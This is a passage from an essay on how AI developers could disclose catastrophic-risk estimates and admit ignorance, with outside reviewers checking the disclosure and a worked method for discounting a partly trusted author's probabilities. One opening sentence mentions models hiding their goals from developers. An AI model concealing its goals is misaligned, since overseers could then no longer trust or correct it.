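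An admission of ignorance is most useful when it is specific. Every space company has to give passengers the same warning about unknown hazards, so the warning can't help them choose between two rockets. If an AI developer said "We have no reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals", people would learn much more than they would from "the future is uncertain", and researchers would learn what to work on.

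Candour may also put a speaker at a disadvantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts owe decision-makers a frank account of what they do and don't know, but that they can do harm if they are so hesitant that other people's overstated claims displace their knowledge. A developer who wrote "no estimate" in half the table might lose the public's attention to someone who confidently said "50 per cent" or "zero". Requiring all developers to use the same form would help, but it would not restrain commentators who aren't developers.

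People also can't work out what to do from a statement of ignorance alone. Tom would probably refuse, while Maya would have to form her own best estimate with less help than she expected. If they believed the developer, they would both at least know that he was not keeping a better estimate from them.

### The author is still an interested party

A developer could fill in every entry truthfully and still slant the disclosure by choosing which test results to mention and which estimates to treat as credible. The developer could also describe a five-year delay as "five more years of safety research" or as "five more years of deaths from cancer".

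The developer should probably write the disclosure itself, and outsiders should check it, with access to the underlying results and the right to publish their objections in the same document. The FAA does not let a space company pass the duty to inform passengers to a third party, because the company has current and complete knowledge of the hazards. AI developers are in a similar position, since they run many of the tests themselves.

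Reviewers can confirm that tests took place, find accidents the developer left out and check that the summary matches the details. A critic could write the entry on the evidence the developer has most reason to neglect. Reviewers may hesitate to offend a developer that chooses and pays them, so a regulator or another independent body should appoint them.

Reviewers cannot certify the central number. Rasmussen's reviewers could not do so even with his calculations. Amodei's reviewers could examine his reasons, but they could not tell from any document whether 25 per cent was right, or even whether he believed it.

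Lohn offers a way to discount the claims of an author whom readers only partly trust. Suppose a developer says he is 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe and 80 per cent certain there won't be one, which leaves nothing for ignorance. A reader who considers him 30 per cent reliable multiplies both figures by 0.3, which gives 6 per cent for a catastrophe, 24 per cent against and 70 per cent for ignorance. The 70 per cent goes to ignorance because his unreliability is not evidence that he is wrong. Lohn compares this to a murder accusation from a witness who is 80 per cent reliable, where the remaining 20 per cent is not evidence that the accused is innocent.

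If outside reviewers confirmed most of the developer's evidence, the reader might raise her rating of his reliability to 70 per cent. She would then assign 14 per cent to a catastrophe, 56 per cent to no catastrophe and 30 per cent to ignorance. The review would have cut her ignorance by more than half without changing the developer's estimate. But she has to choose the reliability ratings herself, 30 per cent before the review and 70 per cent after, and reviewers who disagree with one another may leave her unsure which rating to use.
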